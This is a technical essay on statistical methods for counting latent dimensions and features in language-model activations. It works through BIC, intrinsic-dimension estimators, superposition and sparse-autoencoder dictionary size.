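A GPLVM treats the coordinates of an activation vector as independent given the latent variables. But in a trained network, every coordinate is a different mixture of the same units in the layer below. Sentence length, punctuation and position in the text could each slightly affect thousands of coordinates.

Small effects shared across many coordinates can add up to a large variance in one direction. Suppose 100 coordinates each have independent noise of variance 1, and a shared disturbance adds 0.05 to each variance. The correlation between any two coordinates is below 0.05, which is easy to overlook, but the variance along their common direction is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. With 1,000 independent vectors, including this direction improves the log-likelihood by about 1,540 nats, compared with a BIC penalty of 345. Including it is correct because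 the disturbance is a real shared cause, and it inflates the count only if we wanted to count something other than shared causes.

Allowing correlated noise in the model does not solve this problem. A disturbance shared by all coordinates has the same mathematical form as a latent variable, so the two cannot be distinguished from the data alone. The researcher has to distinguish them through the design of the experiment, for example by giving the network several paraphrases of each sentence and treating the variation between paraphrases as noise. The count would then depend on which differences the researcher considers irrelevant.

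### The noise is neither equal nor Gaussian

Standard GPLVMs give every coordinate the same noise variance. Suppose 50 coordinates have noise of variance 10, another 50 have noise of variance 0.1, and one latent variable adds a total variance of 2 across the low-noise coordinates. Probabilistic PCA, the linear case, uses 50 components on noise before it reaches the latent variable, so unequal noise can inflate the count when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, unequal noise can deflate the count, because a model with no components estimates a noise variance of about 5 and treats the latent variable as part of it. Factor analysis avoids both errors by giving each coordinate its own noise variance.

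Extreme values are a separate problem because they can create components. Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a very few activations in large language models can be 100,000 times as large as the others. They occur at fixed coordinates and on particular tokens, often the first, and hardly change with the input. If one vector among 10,000 has a value only 1,000 times the typical size at some coordinate, it adds 1,000²/10,000, or 100, to the variance there. Excluding such tokens, or using a noise distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian, removes most of this inflation.

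Most trained networks also have no noise when they run, so the same input produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding. A GPLVM treats whatever its latent variables leave unexplained as noise, and the eigenvalues of this remainder need not level off. If the i-th of 1,000 eigenvalues is proportional to 1/i, as in Aitchison's infinite network, BIC would keep about 165 components for 10,000 vectors and about 560 for 100,000. No choice of noise distribution fixes this, because the power law has no boundary between signal and noise.

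### One smooth map and one connected surface

A GPLVM assumes that a single smooth function produces every activation vector. The sharp bends in ReLU networks are a minor problem, because a rougher kernel can fit them. The model also fits the latent positions, so it can represent a sudden jump as a gap between positions.

A more important problem is that a network may represent different kinds of input in different ways. For example, a hundred subjects might each have two latent variables of their own that affect the activations only in texts on that subject. A linear model could need 200 directions for these 200 variables, plus up to 99 for the differences between the subjects' average activations. A GPLVM could instead place the subjects in separate regions of one plane and reuse the same two latent variables in each, giving an estimate of two. That is correct for how much can vary within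 one text, but far too low for everything the layer represents.

Separate clusters cause the same ambiguity even when there is no variation inside them. The ten classes in Aitchison's last layer take up nine linear directions. A GPLVM could place them at ten points along a line, spaced three length-scales apart, where the function's values are almost uncorrelated. One latent variable would then be enough, although the order of the classes along the line would mean nothing. The days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B may be another example, since they behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

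A mixture model can fix the mismatch by giving each cluster its own map and latent variables. Bayesian evidence can then select the number of clusters and the number of dimensions in each. But there is no general rule for combining these numbers into one total, because two clusters may use the same latent variable or different ones, and their activation vectors alone may not be enough to tell which.

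## What happens when dimensions are counted in a network's activations?

Nobody appears to have used the evidence to choose how many latent variables lie behind a language model's activations, based on a non-exhaustive search of preprints up to December 2026. Researchers have counted dimensions in activations in other ways, and a few studies used methods close to the Bayesian one.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, came closest to Bayesian selection of latent dimensions in a network's activations. They modelled activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with mixtures of factor analysers, in which each cluster has its own mean and its own latent factors. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters and fitted each mixture to 100 million activation vectors. Because the fit maximises a likelihood, they could have used BIC to choose the number of factors. Instead,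 they gave every cluster ten, as a compromise between capturing local variation and limiting the computation needed for training.

The number of factors selected with BIC would probably have depended on the number of clusters. In a layer of width 4,096, one more factor adds about 4,096 weights to a cluster, and the penalty for each weight is half the log of the number of vectors in the cluster. With 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 100,000 vectors, and the penalty for the extra factor is 0.24 nats per vector. With 32,000 clusters, the average cluster has only about 3,100 vectors, and the penalty rises to 5.3 nats per vector. The same activations could therefore have more factors per cluster when they are divided into fewer, larger clusters.

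The clusters helped on at least one task. On a benchmark that involves finding where a layer stores the information for answering multiple-choice questions, the mixtures scored 80.2 per cent for Gemma and 70.5 per cent for Llama, while a single factor analyser with the same number of factors scored about 35 per cent for both. On a second benchmark, with questions about countries, languages and continents, the single factor analyser did as well as the mixtures.

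Two other studies use similar tools to count something else. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses BIC to choose the number of clusters among a single feature's effects on a model's output, and warns that choosing one cluster does not prove there is only one. *ARD-VAE* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) uses a prior similar to automatic relevance determination to find which latent variables a variational autoencoder needs, but does not apply it to language models.

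### A spectrum without a floor

Even without a published count, we can calculate what the linear version of the procedure would do with a power-law spectrum like the one in the previous section. Take a layer of width 4,096 in which the i-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1/i, and ignore sampling noise, so that the sample has exactly these eigenvalues. Let d be the amount by which the k-th eigenvalue exceeds the mean of the eigenvalues after it, as a fraction of that mean. From the likelihood that Drton and colleagues give, BIC keeps the k-th component if

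(n/2) × (d − ln(1 + d)) > ((p − k + 1)/2) × ln n

where n is the number of activation vectors and p is the width. The left side is the gain in fit, very nearly, and the right side is the BIC penalty for one more component.

For example, the 1,096th eigenvalue is 0.000912 and the 3,000 after it have a mean of 0.000439, so d is 1.077. With 100,000 vectors, the component improves the log-likelihood by about 17,300 nats. The penalty is slightly lower, at 17,275 nats, so BIC keeps the component. It rejects the next one. Repeating the calculation for other sample sizes gives:

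| Activation vectors | Components kept | Share of variance they hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 200 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 1,096 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,910 | 96% |
| 10,000,000 | 3,893 | 99% |

The representation is the same in every row, but the count grows because the eigenvalues never level off into the equal noise that probabilistic PCA assumes. After 1,096 components, the remaining eigenvalues still differ by a factor of almost four, and each further component corrects the model's error in one direction. The 2,000th component improves the log-likelihood by only 0.041 nats per vector, which comes to 4,100 nats with 100,000 vectors and 41,000 with a million. The penalty for adding it rises only from 12,100 to 14,500 nats, so BIC includes the component only with the larger sample.

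If the noise model were correct, the count would stop changing as the sample grew. Suppose 50 directions have variance 10 and the other 4,046 have variance 1. BIC then keeps 50 components at all four sample sizes, because a 51st would not improve the fit.

If the noise model included the power law, with noise eigenvalues assumed to fall as 1/i, the model would need no components, even though the largest eigenvalue is 4,096 times the smallest. For this spectrum, the assumed noise and the sample size together determine the number of components.

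### Measured spectra

Real activations often have spectra of roughly this kind. For *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with 12, 36 and 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters. They fitted power laws to ranges of eigenvalues below the largest, such as the 100th to the 200th in the smallest models. Early in training, the exponents were between about 0.6 and 1, where 1 corresponds to the 1/i spectrum. If the exponent were 0.6 across the whole spectrum, BIC would keep about 490 components at 100,000 vectors and 3,590 at ten million, so the count would still grow with the sample. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) also fits power laws to activations, taken from inside the feed-forward blocks of models including LLaMA.

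The largest eigenvalues can fall faster than 1/i. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components held between 40 and 90 per cent of the variance in six language models with widths of around 5,000, compared with 45 per cent in the 1/i example. Even when 30 components hold 90 per cent of the variance, BIC may select more than 30, because it keeps adding components as long as the remaining variance is uneven enough to improve the fit.

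A power-law spectrum isn't evidence of learning either. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports a spectrum close to a power law at every layer when small photographs were passed through a network with four hidden layers and random, untrained weights. The photographs already had such a spectrum, and the layers largely preserved it. This is another reason to compare a trained network's dimension count with an untrained copy's.

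Training changes the activation spectrum, but this change need not correspond to a change in ability. Liu and colleagues compared networks of the same design that were trained with different batch sizes (the amount of text processed before each weight update) but had reached the same loss, and so predicted text equally well. The networks' activation spectra differed systematically. BIC could therefore give different counts for two networks that perform equally well.

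The small eigenvalues contain more than noise. In the 12-layer models, the slope of the tail early in training predicted which batch sizes would need the most text to reach the target loss, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 within each design. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that the spectrum became steeper in deeper layers and flatter as training went on.

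A linear count can work when the data come from a simple, known source. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained a small language model on artificial sequences generated by five independent factors. About ten components were enough to explain 95 per cent of the variance in its activations, as the paper's theory predicted. Even here, the number of linear dimensions was about twice the number of factors.

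### The participation ratio

The participation ratio needs no noise model. For eigenvalues λ₁ to λₚ it is:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²)

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is m. For the 1/i spectrum, it is about 48. Keeping 70 per cent of that spectrum's variance, the common cut-off from the first section, would require 284 components.

The ratio is so much lower because squaring the eigenvalues gives the largest ones most of the influence. If a single direction holds half the variance, the ratio cannot exceed four, no matter how many dimensions share the other half. The extreme activations described in the previous section could therefore keep the ratio low even if the rest of the layer's activity spans many dimensions.

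The measured participation ratio changes with sample size, even though the true ratio does not. For independent Gaussian vectors, the reciprocal of the measured ratio is roughly 1/PR + 1/n, where PR is the true ratio and n is the number of vectors. A true value of 48 would be measured as about 32 with 100 vectors and 46 with 1,000. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) presents a corrected estimator that removes most of this bias. The estimator recovered the known dimension of artificial data, and its results for brain recordings and a large language model stayed the same as the sample size changed.

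Noise, by contrast, raises the ratio. Adding equal noise in every direction to the 1/i spectrum until the total variance doubles raises the ratio from 48 to 186. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for a table of average activation vectors, one for each token, calculated from a limited number of contexts. Each average has some random error, which is larger for tokens whose activations vary more with context. Better models have more of this variation, so noise could make them seem higher-dimensional than weaker models even if the true averages were equally spread out.

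The paper solves this by dividing the contexts into two halves, calculating the averages separately for each, and using the covariance between the halves. Errors in one half are independent of errors in the other, so they tend to cancel, while real differences between tokens appear in both. The same idea would work for repeated measurements of any quantity, but someone must first decide which differences count as error. This method treats the effect of context as error, although a language model needs context to predict the next word.

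### Counting by distance to neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators aim at the intrinsic dimension D, the exponent in the growth law from the first section.

Suppose that a point's second-nearest neighbour is at distance r₂. If the density is constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the point is then x⁻ᴰ. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds x with probability x⁻ᴰ, and its logarithm has an average of 1/D. The TwoNN estimator inverts this average over n points:

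D̂ = n / (log μ₁ + … + log μₙ)

On a curve, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. This ratio falls to 1.41 on a surface, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0035 in 200, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart.

The maximum-likelihood estimator uses k neighbours instead of two. If Tⱼ(x) is the distance from point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x is:

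D̂ₖ(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(Tₖ(x)/Tⱼ(x)) ]⁻¹

The sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. One can average the estimates from different points directly, or average their reciprocals and invert the result. With ten neighbours, direct averaging overestimates the dimension by an eighth even when all the assumptions hold, because a few very small sums produce very large estimates. Averaging the reciprocals avoids this overestimate.

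A third estimator, GRIDE, compares two more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. Researchers can estimate the dimension at several scales by changing which neighbours it uses.

All three assume that the density is constant across each neighbourhood, which requires the neighbours to be close. This is hard to achieve in high dimensions, because halving the distance between neighbours on a 20-dimensional surface takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many points.

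### Estimates for language models

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applied TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator to six models, using about 1,800 activation vectors per layer from Wikipedia passages. The peaks below exclude the initial layer, before the network has combined any information from different tokens:

| Model | Width | TwoNN, peak | Maximum likelihood, peak | Maximum likelihood, final layer |
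|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The estimates rise to a peak in the middle layers and then fall. The TwoNN peaks are all between 19 and 22, although the widest models are almost three times as wide as the narrowest. Mabrok interprets this as evidence that the activations lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer. That may be right, but the peaks could also be similar because all six models processed text from the same source, or because the estimates share a bias, since the sample was small for estimating 20 dimensions.

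Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 models with widths from 768 to 4,096. They used only the activation vector of the last token in each prompt, where the model produces its answer. Most of their estimates of dimension were between 5 and 37. The estimates rose and fell across layers, most clearly in the output of each layer's feed-forward block and more gradually in the running total to which every block adds its output. A count therefore depends on which vectors inside a layer one records. It also depends on the prompt, since adding worked examples lowered the final-layer estimate.

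Some studies apply the same estimators to individual texts. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) treated the activation vectors that the language model BERT produced for each 150-token text as a separate cloud of points. TwoNN gave 2.08 for a passage from a website's privacy policy and 9.07 for a description of a lake and its surroundings. Among texts that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data, other language models were less likely to have memorised those with higher estimates. These estimates describe how varied the tokens within one text are, so they are not comparable with a layer's dimension across many texts.

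### Which neighbours the estimator sees

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that the choice of sample can reverse a result. They took 10,000 activation vectors for nouns and 10,000 for prepositions from the model Qwen3-8B and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each set using GRIDE with the 64th and 128th neighbours. Nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer. However, the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so the difference need not reflect a greater variety of meaning among nouns. When they used 25 different words from each class, with 400 examples of each, prepositions had the higher estimate.

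This happens because activation vectors for the same word tend to cluster. Nouns in the first sample had about four examples each on average, so nearly all of a noun vector's 128 nearest neighbours had to be other nouns. Prepositions had more than 200 each, so a preposition vector's neighbours could all be the same word in different contexts. The estimator therefore measured differences between words for nouns, but mostly how one word varies with context for prepositions.

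Osman and colleagues derived the point at which the estimator changes from one kind of measurement to the other. If N vectors are divided equally among w words, each word has N/w examples. An estimator that uses each vector's k nearest neighbours begins to include vectors from other words when N/w falls to k, that is, when w = N/k. With 10,000 vectors and k = 128, this happens at about 78 words. They tested the formula with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns and six values of k from 16 to 512, and the change occurred where predicted at every scale. They found the same pattern in seven other models.

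A more varied vocabulary lowered the estimate before the transition and raised it afterwards. Researchers could therefore report that vocabulary raises or lowers the dimension, depending on the k they chose. The clusters were less distinct in the last layers, where only 20 to 40 per cent of the neighbours in the range tested were the same word in the most varied samples. The estimator may therefore measure different things in early and late layers, even at a fixed k.

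### Do the estimates track dimension at all?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates do not follow the true intrinsic dimension of a representation, even approximately. Nearest-neighbour estimators were already known to underestimate high dimensions, but many researchers still trusted comparisons between layers because they assumed the bias was similar in each.

Their main argument starts from the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which cannot increase the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor L. All the data within a distance r of a point before the layer must then lie within Lr of the corresponding point after it, so the larger ball in the output contains at least as much data as the smaller ball in the input. As r shrinks to zero, the exponent in the growth law, and hence the intrinsic dimension, cannot increase from one layer to the next. But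 the estimates usually rise in the early layers. They also rose when Schulte and Rügamer analysed image classes separately, so mixing several surfaces does not explain the rise.

The contradiction is even sharper for language models. There are finitely many tokens, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length. Each prompt produces one activation vector at its last token, so the possible vectors are separate points. Their exact intrinsic dimension is therefore zero, and an estimate of 20 is wrong in this strict sense.

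To find out what the estimators respond to, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, near and distant neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios of their distances towards one and the estimates up. The width of the layers could not be the cause, because it never changed. The average angle between activation vectors hardly changed either. The best match was the entropy of the eigenvalues:

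S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i. The entropy rose and fell across the layers in nearly the same pattern as the estimates, which suggests that the estimators were responding to how widely the variance was spread over linear directions. Taking the exponential of the entropy turns it into a count, which is about 431 for the 1/i spectrum, nine times the participation ratio.

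The theorem rules out a literal interpretation of the estimates, but they may still describe the data at the scale of the spacing between sampled points. Suppose 100 points are scattered over a strip one metre long and one millimetre wide. Neighbours are about a centimetre apart, much more than the strip's width, so an estimator gives a value near one. If a layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about two. The exact dimension stays two, as the theorem requires, but the layer has made the strip's width large enough to detect.

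On this interpretation, the rise in early layers could mean that the network amplifies small differences between prompts. But the estimate would depend on the number of points, just as BIC's count does. With enough points on the original strip, neighbours would be much less than a millimetre apart, and the estimator would have returned two dimensions even before the stretching.

### Putting a prior on the dimension

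The TwoNN estimator has a simple Bayesian version. Since the logarithm of each distance ratio has an exponential distribution with rate D, we can give D a gamma prior with parameters a and b. If the ratios are independent, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with parameters:

a + n and b + log μ₁ + … + log μₙ

With a weak prior, the posterior mean is close to the ordinary estimate, D, and the posterior standard deviation is about D/√n, where n is the number of vectors. For an estimate of 20 from 1,800 vectors, as in Mabrok's study, this gives 20 ± 0.5.

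The narrow interval is misleading because it is calculated as if the model were correct, which leaves out the error from uneven density and distant neighbours. The calculation also treats the 1,800 tokens as independent, although many come from the same passages. A prior centred on a higher dimension would barely help unless it were very strong, because 1,800 observations would outweigh it.

This kind of Bayesian inference also differs from the selection procedure in the earlier sections because it has no penalty for each extra dimension. D is a single continuous parameter, so a value of 30 uses no more parameters than a value of 20. The result can also be a fraction, such as 20.9, so it is not a count of latent variables.

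Model selection becomes relevant if different parts of the data have different dimensions. Hidalgo, a Bayesian method that Allegra and colleagues published in 2020, groups the points and estimates a separate dimension for each group. One could then choose the number of groups by comparing the evidence for each number. Joshi and colleagues mention Hidalgo as a possible improvement, but assume a single surface and leave the extension to future work.

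### Dimension and accuracy

If an estimate of dimension reflected what a model can do, we would expect the estimate to vary with the model's accuracy. Joshi and colleagues tested this on tasks that included grammar, news topics, sentiment, causal reasoning, and school and university subjects. They converted each layer's activations directly into a prediction and measured its accuracy to see at which layer an answer emerged.

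Within individual models, the dimension estimates were somewhat related to performance. The estimates rose and fell across the layers only on tasks where the model did clearly better than the baseline, and on science and mathematics questions, accuracy increased most sharply after the peak. But in larger Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy began to rise after the estimate reached a low point instead of a peak. Joshi and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations and do not claim that the change in dimension causes the model to settle on an answer.

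Across models, the connection between estimated dimension and accuracy was weaker still. Among LLaMA models, a lower estimate in the final layer tended to go with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between data sets. The correlation disappeared when Joshi and colleagues considered all the models that beat the baseline. The estimate may therefore help identify models that cannot do a task at all, but it does not show which of the others do it better.

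## What if a network stores more features than it has dimensions?

A layer of width d has at most d directions of variance, so no method that counts such directions can return more than d. If superposition lets the layer store more than d features, any such count will be too low. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks.

### Five features in two dimensions

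One of their networks compresses five numbers, the features, into two and then reconstructs all five. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If x is the list of features and W is a matrix with one column for each feature, the network computes:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighting some features more than others. Without the ReLU, the best network stores the two most important features at right angles and discards the other three, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the result depends on how often each feature is zero. If the features are nearly always active, the network again stores two. If each is zero 80 per cent of the time, it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees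 apart.

To read a feature from h, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction. If the features form a regular pentagon and only one is active, with the value 1, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the readings of 0.31. But if two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1, h points exactly along the inactive feature between them. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error "interference". When each feature is active 10 per cent of the time, two or more are active in only 8 per cent of inputs, so storing three extra features is worth the occasional mistake.

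Now suppose we have only the values of h and want to count the features. If the five features are independent and each has variance s², the covariance matrix of h is s² times the sum of aaᵀ over the five directions a. For a pentagon, the squared cosines add up to 2.5, the squared sines add up to 2.5, and the cross terms cancel:

covariance of h = 2.5 s² × I

The variance is the same in every direction, so adding a component would not improve the fit of probabilistic PCA, and the method gives a count of zero. Factor analysis also gives zero, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The participation ratio is two. If the pentagon lay in a plane of a wider layer, with weaker noise in the other directions, probabilistic PCA would also give two.

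More data would not help, because the covariance matrix doesn't determine the number of features. Two features at right angles, each with 2.5 times the variance, produce the same matrix, and so can seven or a thousand equally spaced features. If the features were Gaussian, h would be Gaussian too, and its mean and covariance would describe it completely, so no method could distinguish five features from two.

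Sparse features are different because they also affect the shape of the distribution. In the pentagon, 59 per cent of the activation vectors lie at the origin, 33 per cent lie on one of five rays, and 8 per cent lie elsewhere, so a scatter plot would show a star with five arms. A latent variable model whose prior makes most latent variables likely to be zero can explain the star with five latent variables but not with two. Unlike probabilistic PCA, it can also identify the individual directions, because rotating them would move them off the arms.

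### Width sets almost no limit

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many neurons are needed to store m features if at most k features are active at once. They require that a linear probe can read every feature with an error below a fixed tolerance. A number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough, and they prove that the number cannot be much smaller.

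For a fixed number of active features, k, doubling the number of neurons therefore squares the number of features that can fit. Doubling k requires roughly four times as many neurons. The construction uses directions so close to perpendicular that each active feature adds at most 1/k of the tolerance to any other feature's reading. Random directions meet this condition if there are enough dimensions. With a nonlinear decoder, the required number of neurons grows only in proportion to k.

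These results mean that a layer's width is almost useless as an upper bound on the number of features. They concern capacity, though, so they don't show that any trained network comes near the limit.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding features in superposition is a sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that someone trains on the recorded activation vectors of a larger one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations for an activation vector x:

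f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

Each column of W₂ is one direction in activation space, and the set of columns is called the dictionary. Each entry of f specifies how strongly the corresponding column contributes to x, and the λ term keeps most entries at zero. Fixing the length of every column at 1 prevents the autoencoder from avoiding this penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂. Other versions penalise the number of nonzero entries in f or allow only a fixed number of them.

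The researcher chooses the number of entries before training. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) observe in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* that people generally treat this number as unimportant or tune it for each application. The loss can't select the number of entries, for the same reason that maximum likelihood can't select a model's dimension.

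*Priors in Time* (2025) gives the loss a Bayesian interpretation, in which the squared error corresponds to minus the log-likelihood and the penalty to minus the log prior. Training therefore finds the most probable values of f but, like the original GPLVM, does not average over all possible values.

### Why entries split

Larger dictionaries often divide an entry of a smaller one into several, which is called feature splitting. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that a smaller dictionary had one entry for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, while a larger one had separate entries for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text. In a related effect called absorption, an entry for words starting with S fails to activate on "short" because a more specific entry activates instead.

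*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective alone can produce both effects. Suppose two neighbouring features in the pentagon both have the value 1. Representing them with two entries adds 2 to the sum that λ multiplies. A new entry pointing halfway between them can reproduce the same vector with a value of 1.62, because the sum of two vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than their lengths added together. If the autoencoder has room for another entry, adding one for this combination lowers the loss, even though the network stores no such feature.

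The same argument applies to any vector that uses two or more entries, so in a wide enough dictionary, a solution with one entry for each data point reaches the lowest loss. Data points on the same ray can share an entry. If the pentagon's features were never active together, all the data would lie on five rays, and a sixth entry would not lower the loss. In real text, features combine in many proportions, so the number of rays could be enormous.

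Hierarchies of features split for a similar reason. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" entry and a "labrador" entry that activates only when "dog" does, unless the two point in the same direction. It must instead use entries that never activate together, such as "labrador" and "other dogs". He tested a pairwise version of the condition on an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of entries. He did find violations when he ran the autoencoder on French, German or computer code, which were unlike its training data.

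Feature splitting is therefore poor evidence about what a network stores. It would happen even if the network had separate directions for dogs and Labradors.

### Choosing the size by description length

We could choose the dictionary size by adding a penalty for naming entries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use description length, which is another way of expressing the evidence, as an earlier section explained. They imagine sending activation vectors to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active entry, the sender transmits which entry it is and how strongly it is active. If L₀ entries are active on average, the dictionary has D entries and each strength takes B bits, the length per vector is at most about:

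L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active entries for the same accuracy, but naming each one takes more bits. For GPT-2 Small, with B = 7, the formula gives:

| What the sender transmits | Active entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of a dictionary of 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| All 768 coordinates of the activation vector | 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

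Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure. But the comparison is not quite fair, as they acknowledge, because the autoencoder reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance and the other two methods reproduce all of it.

Under this formula, doubling the dictionary to 50,000 entries adds one bit for each active entry, or 65 bits per token. The larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of active entries from 65 to about 62 without increasing the error. Unlike BIC's penalty per vector, the added bits per token don't shrink as the sample grows, because the sender has to identify the active entries for every token. The preferred dictionary size can therefore level off instead of growing with the sample.

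The dictionary also takes bits to send. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 directions of 768 coordinates take about 134 million bits. Spread over a billion tokens, this is 0.13 bits per token, so ignoring it makes little difference in a large sample.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had a dictionary of intermediate size, whose entries resembled pen strokes. Smaller dictionaries contained fragments or blurred patterns, and larger ones contained entries close to whole digits from the data. The result is encouraging because strokes are reusable parts of digits, but the test used image pixels rather than a network's activations.

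Description length can also limit splitting. Suppose two features are each active 10 per cent of the time, and compare a dictionary that has one entry for each with one that has a third entry for their combination:

| How often both are active | Bits with two entries | Bits with three | Active entries with two | Active entries with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
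| 5% | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Splitting features into mutually exclusive entries always reduces the average number of active entries, so a method that only rewards sparsity will always split them. Splitting shortens the description only when the features occur together often enough. A code that sends "dog" first, and "labrador" only if "dog" is active, is even shorter than one that sends two exclusive entries, so minimising description length can also produce a hierarchy instead of a split.

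However, the selected size depends on how much error the researcher accepts, since a stricter limit generally requires more entries. It also depends on which descriptions are allowed. The activations are a fixed function of the text, so a receiver who had the network could compute them from the text alone, which takes about 16 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such descriptions by requiring each entry to be understandable on its own and the explanation of several entries together to be the sum of their separate explanations. These requirements are reasonable for interpretability, but they come from what people find useful, not from the evidence.

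### Letting the data set the number

A fully Bayesian method would put a prior on the number of features as well. The best-known prior of this kind is the Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced. *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis* (2017) describes it as a line of customers at a buffet with infinitely many dishes. In our case, the customers are activation vectors and the dishes are features:

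1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α.
2. The n-th customer takes each dish that others have already tried with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it.
3. The same customer then tries some new dishes, whose number has a Poisson distribution with mean α/n.

Under the buffet prior, each vector has α active features on average. The prior sets no limit on the number of features, but a finite sample always uses finitely many. A feature model then gives each feature a direction and represents each vector as the sum of its active features' directions plus noise. Infinite independent component analysis, a version described in *Spectral Methods for Nonparametric Models* (2017), also gives each active feature a strength, which makes it close to a Bayesian sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature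 Latent Variable Modeling* (Zhang, 2022) combines the buffet prior with a nonlinear map from latent variables to data.

The prior still contains assumptions about the count. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017) explains that the expected total for n vectors is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). Setting α to 65, the number of active features per token in the GPT-2 dictionary, gives about 936 features for a million tokens and 1,385 for a billion, far fewer than 25,000. The data can override the prior, but the paper warns that the prior may be inappropriate when many features are expected. The expected total also keeps growing slowly with the sample, so the process estimates how many features have appeared so far and does not assume a fixed total.

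Nobody appears to have fitted such a model to a language model's activations. The amount of computation may be one reason, since the fit would have to determine whether each feature is active for each token, and a million tokens and 25,000 features would require 25 billion of these decisions.

Approximations take less computation. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) derives a loss from a related prior, with an extra penalty on each entry's largest value across the data. This penalty is zero only for entries that are never used. On small patches of photographs, the fit used fewer than a tenth of the 128 available entries, and its error was 0.099, compared with 0.112 without the extra penalty.

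The method switches off entries much as automatic relevance determination switches off dimensions. But it optimises the dictionary instead of averaging over it, so its loss is not the evidence. An entry's largest value cannot exceed 1 in this model, so the extra penalty is bounded, while the improvement in fit adds up over all the data. With enough data, even a rarely useful entry would improve the fit by more than its extra penalty.

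### Curved features have no natural number of entries

All these methods assume that features are separate directions. The invented network in the first section stores a time as an angle on a circle, which most people would call one feature. A dictionary that uses one entry at a time needs many directions to cover the circle. It needs 19 equally spaced entries to keep the average squared error below 1 per cent of the squared radius, and 58 to keep it below 0.1 per cent. If two entries can be active together, three are enough to reproduce the circle exactly.

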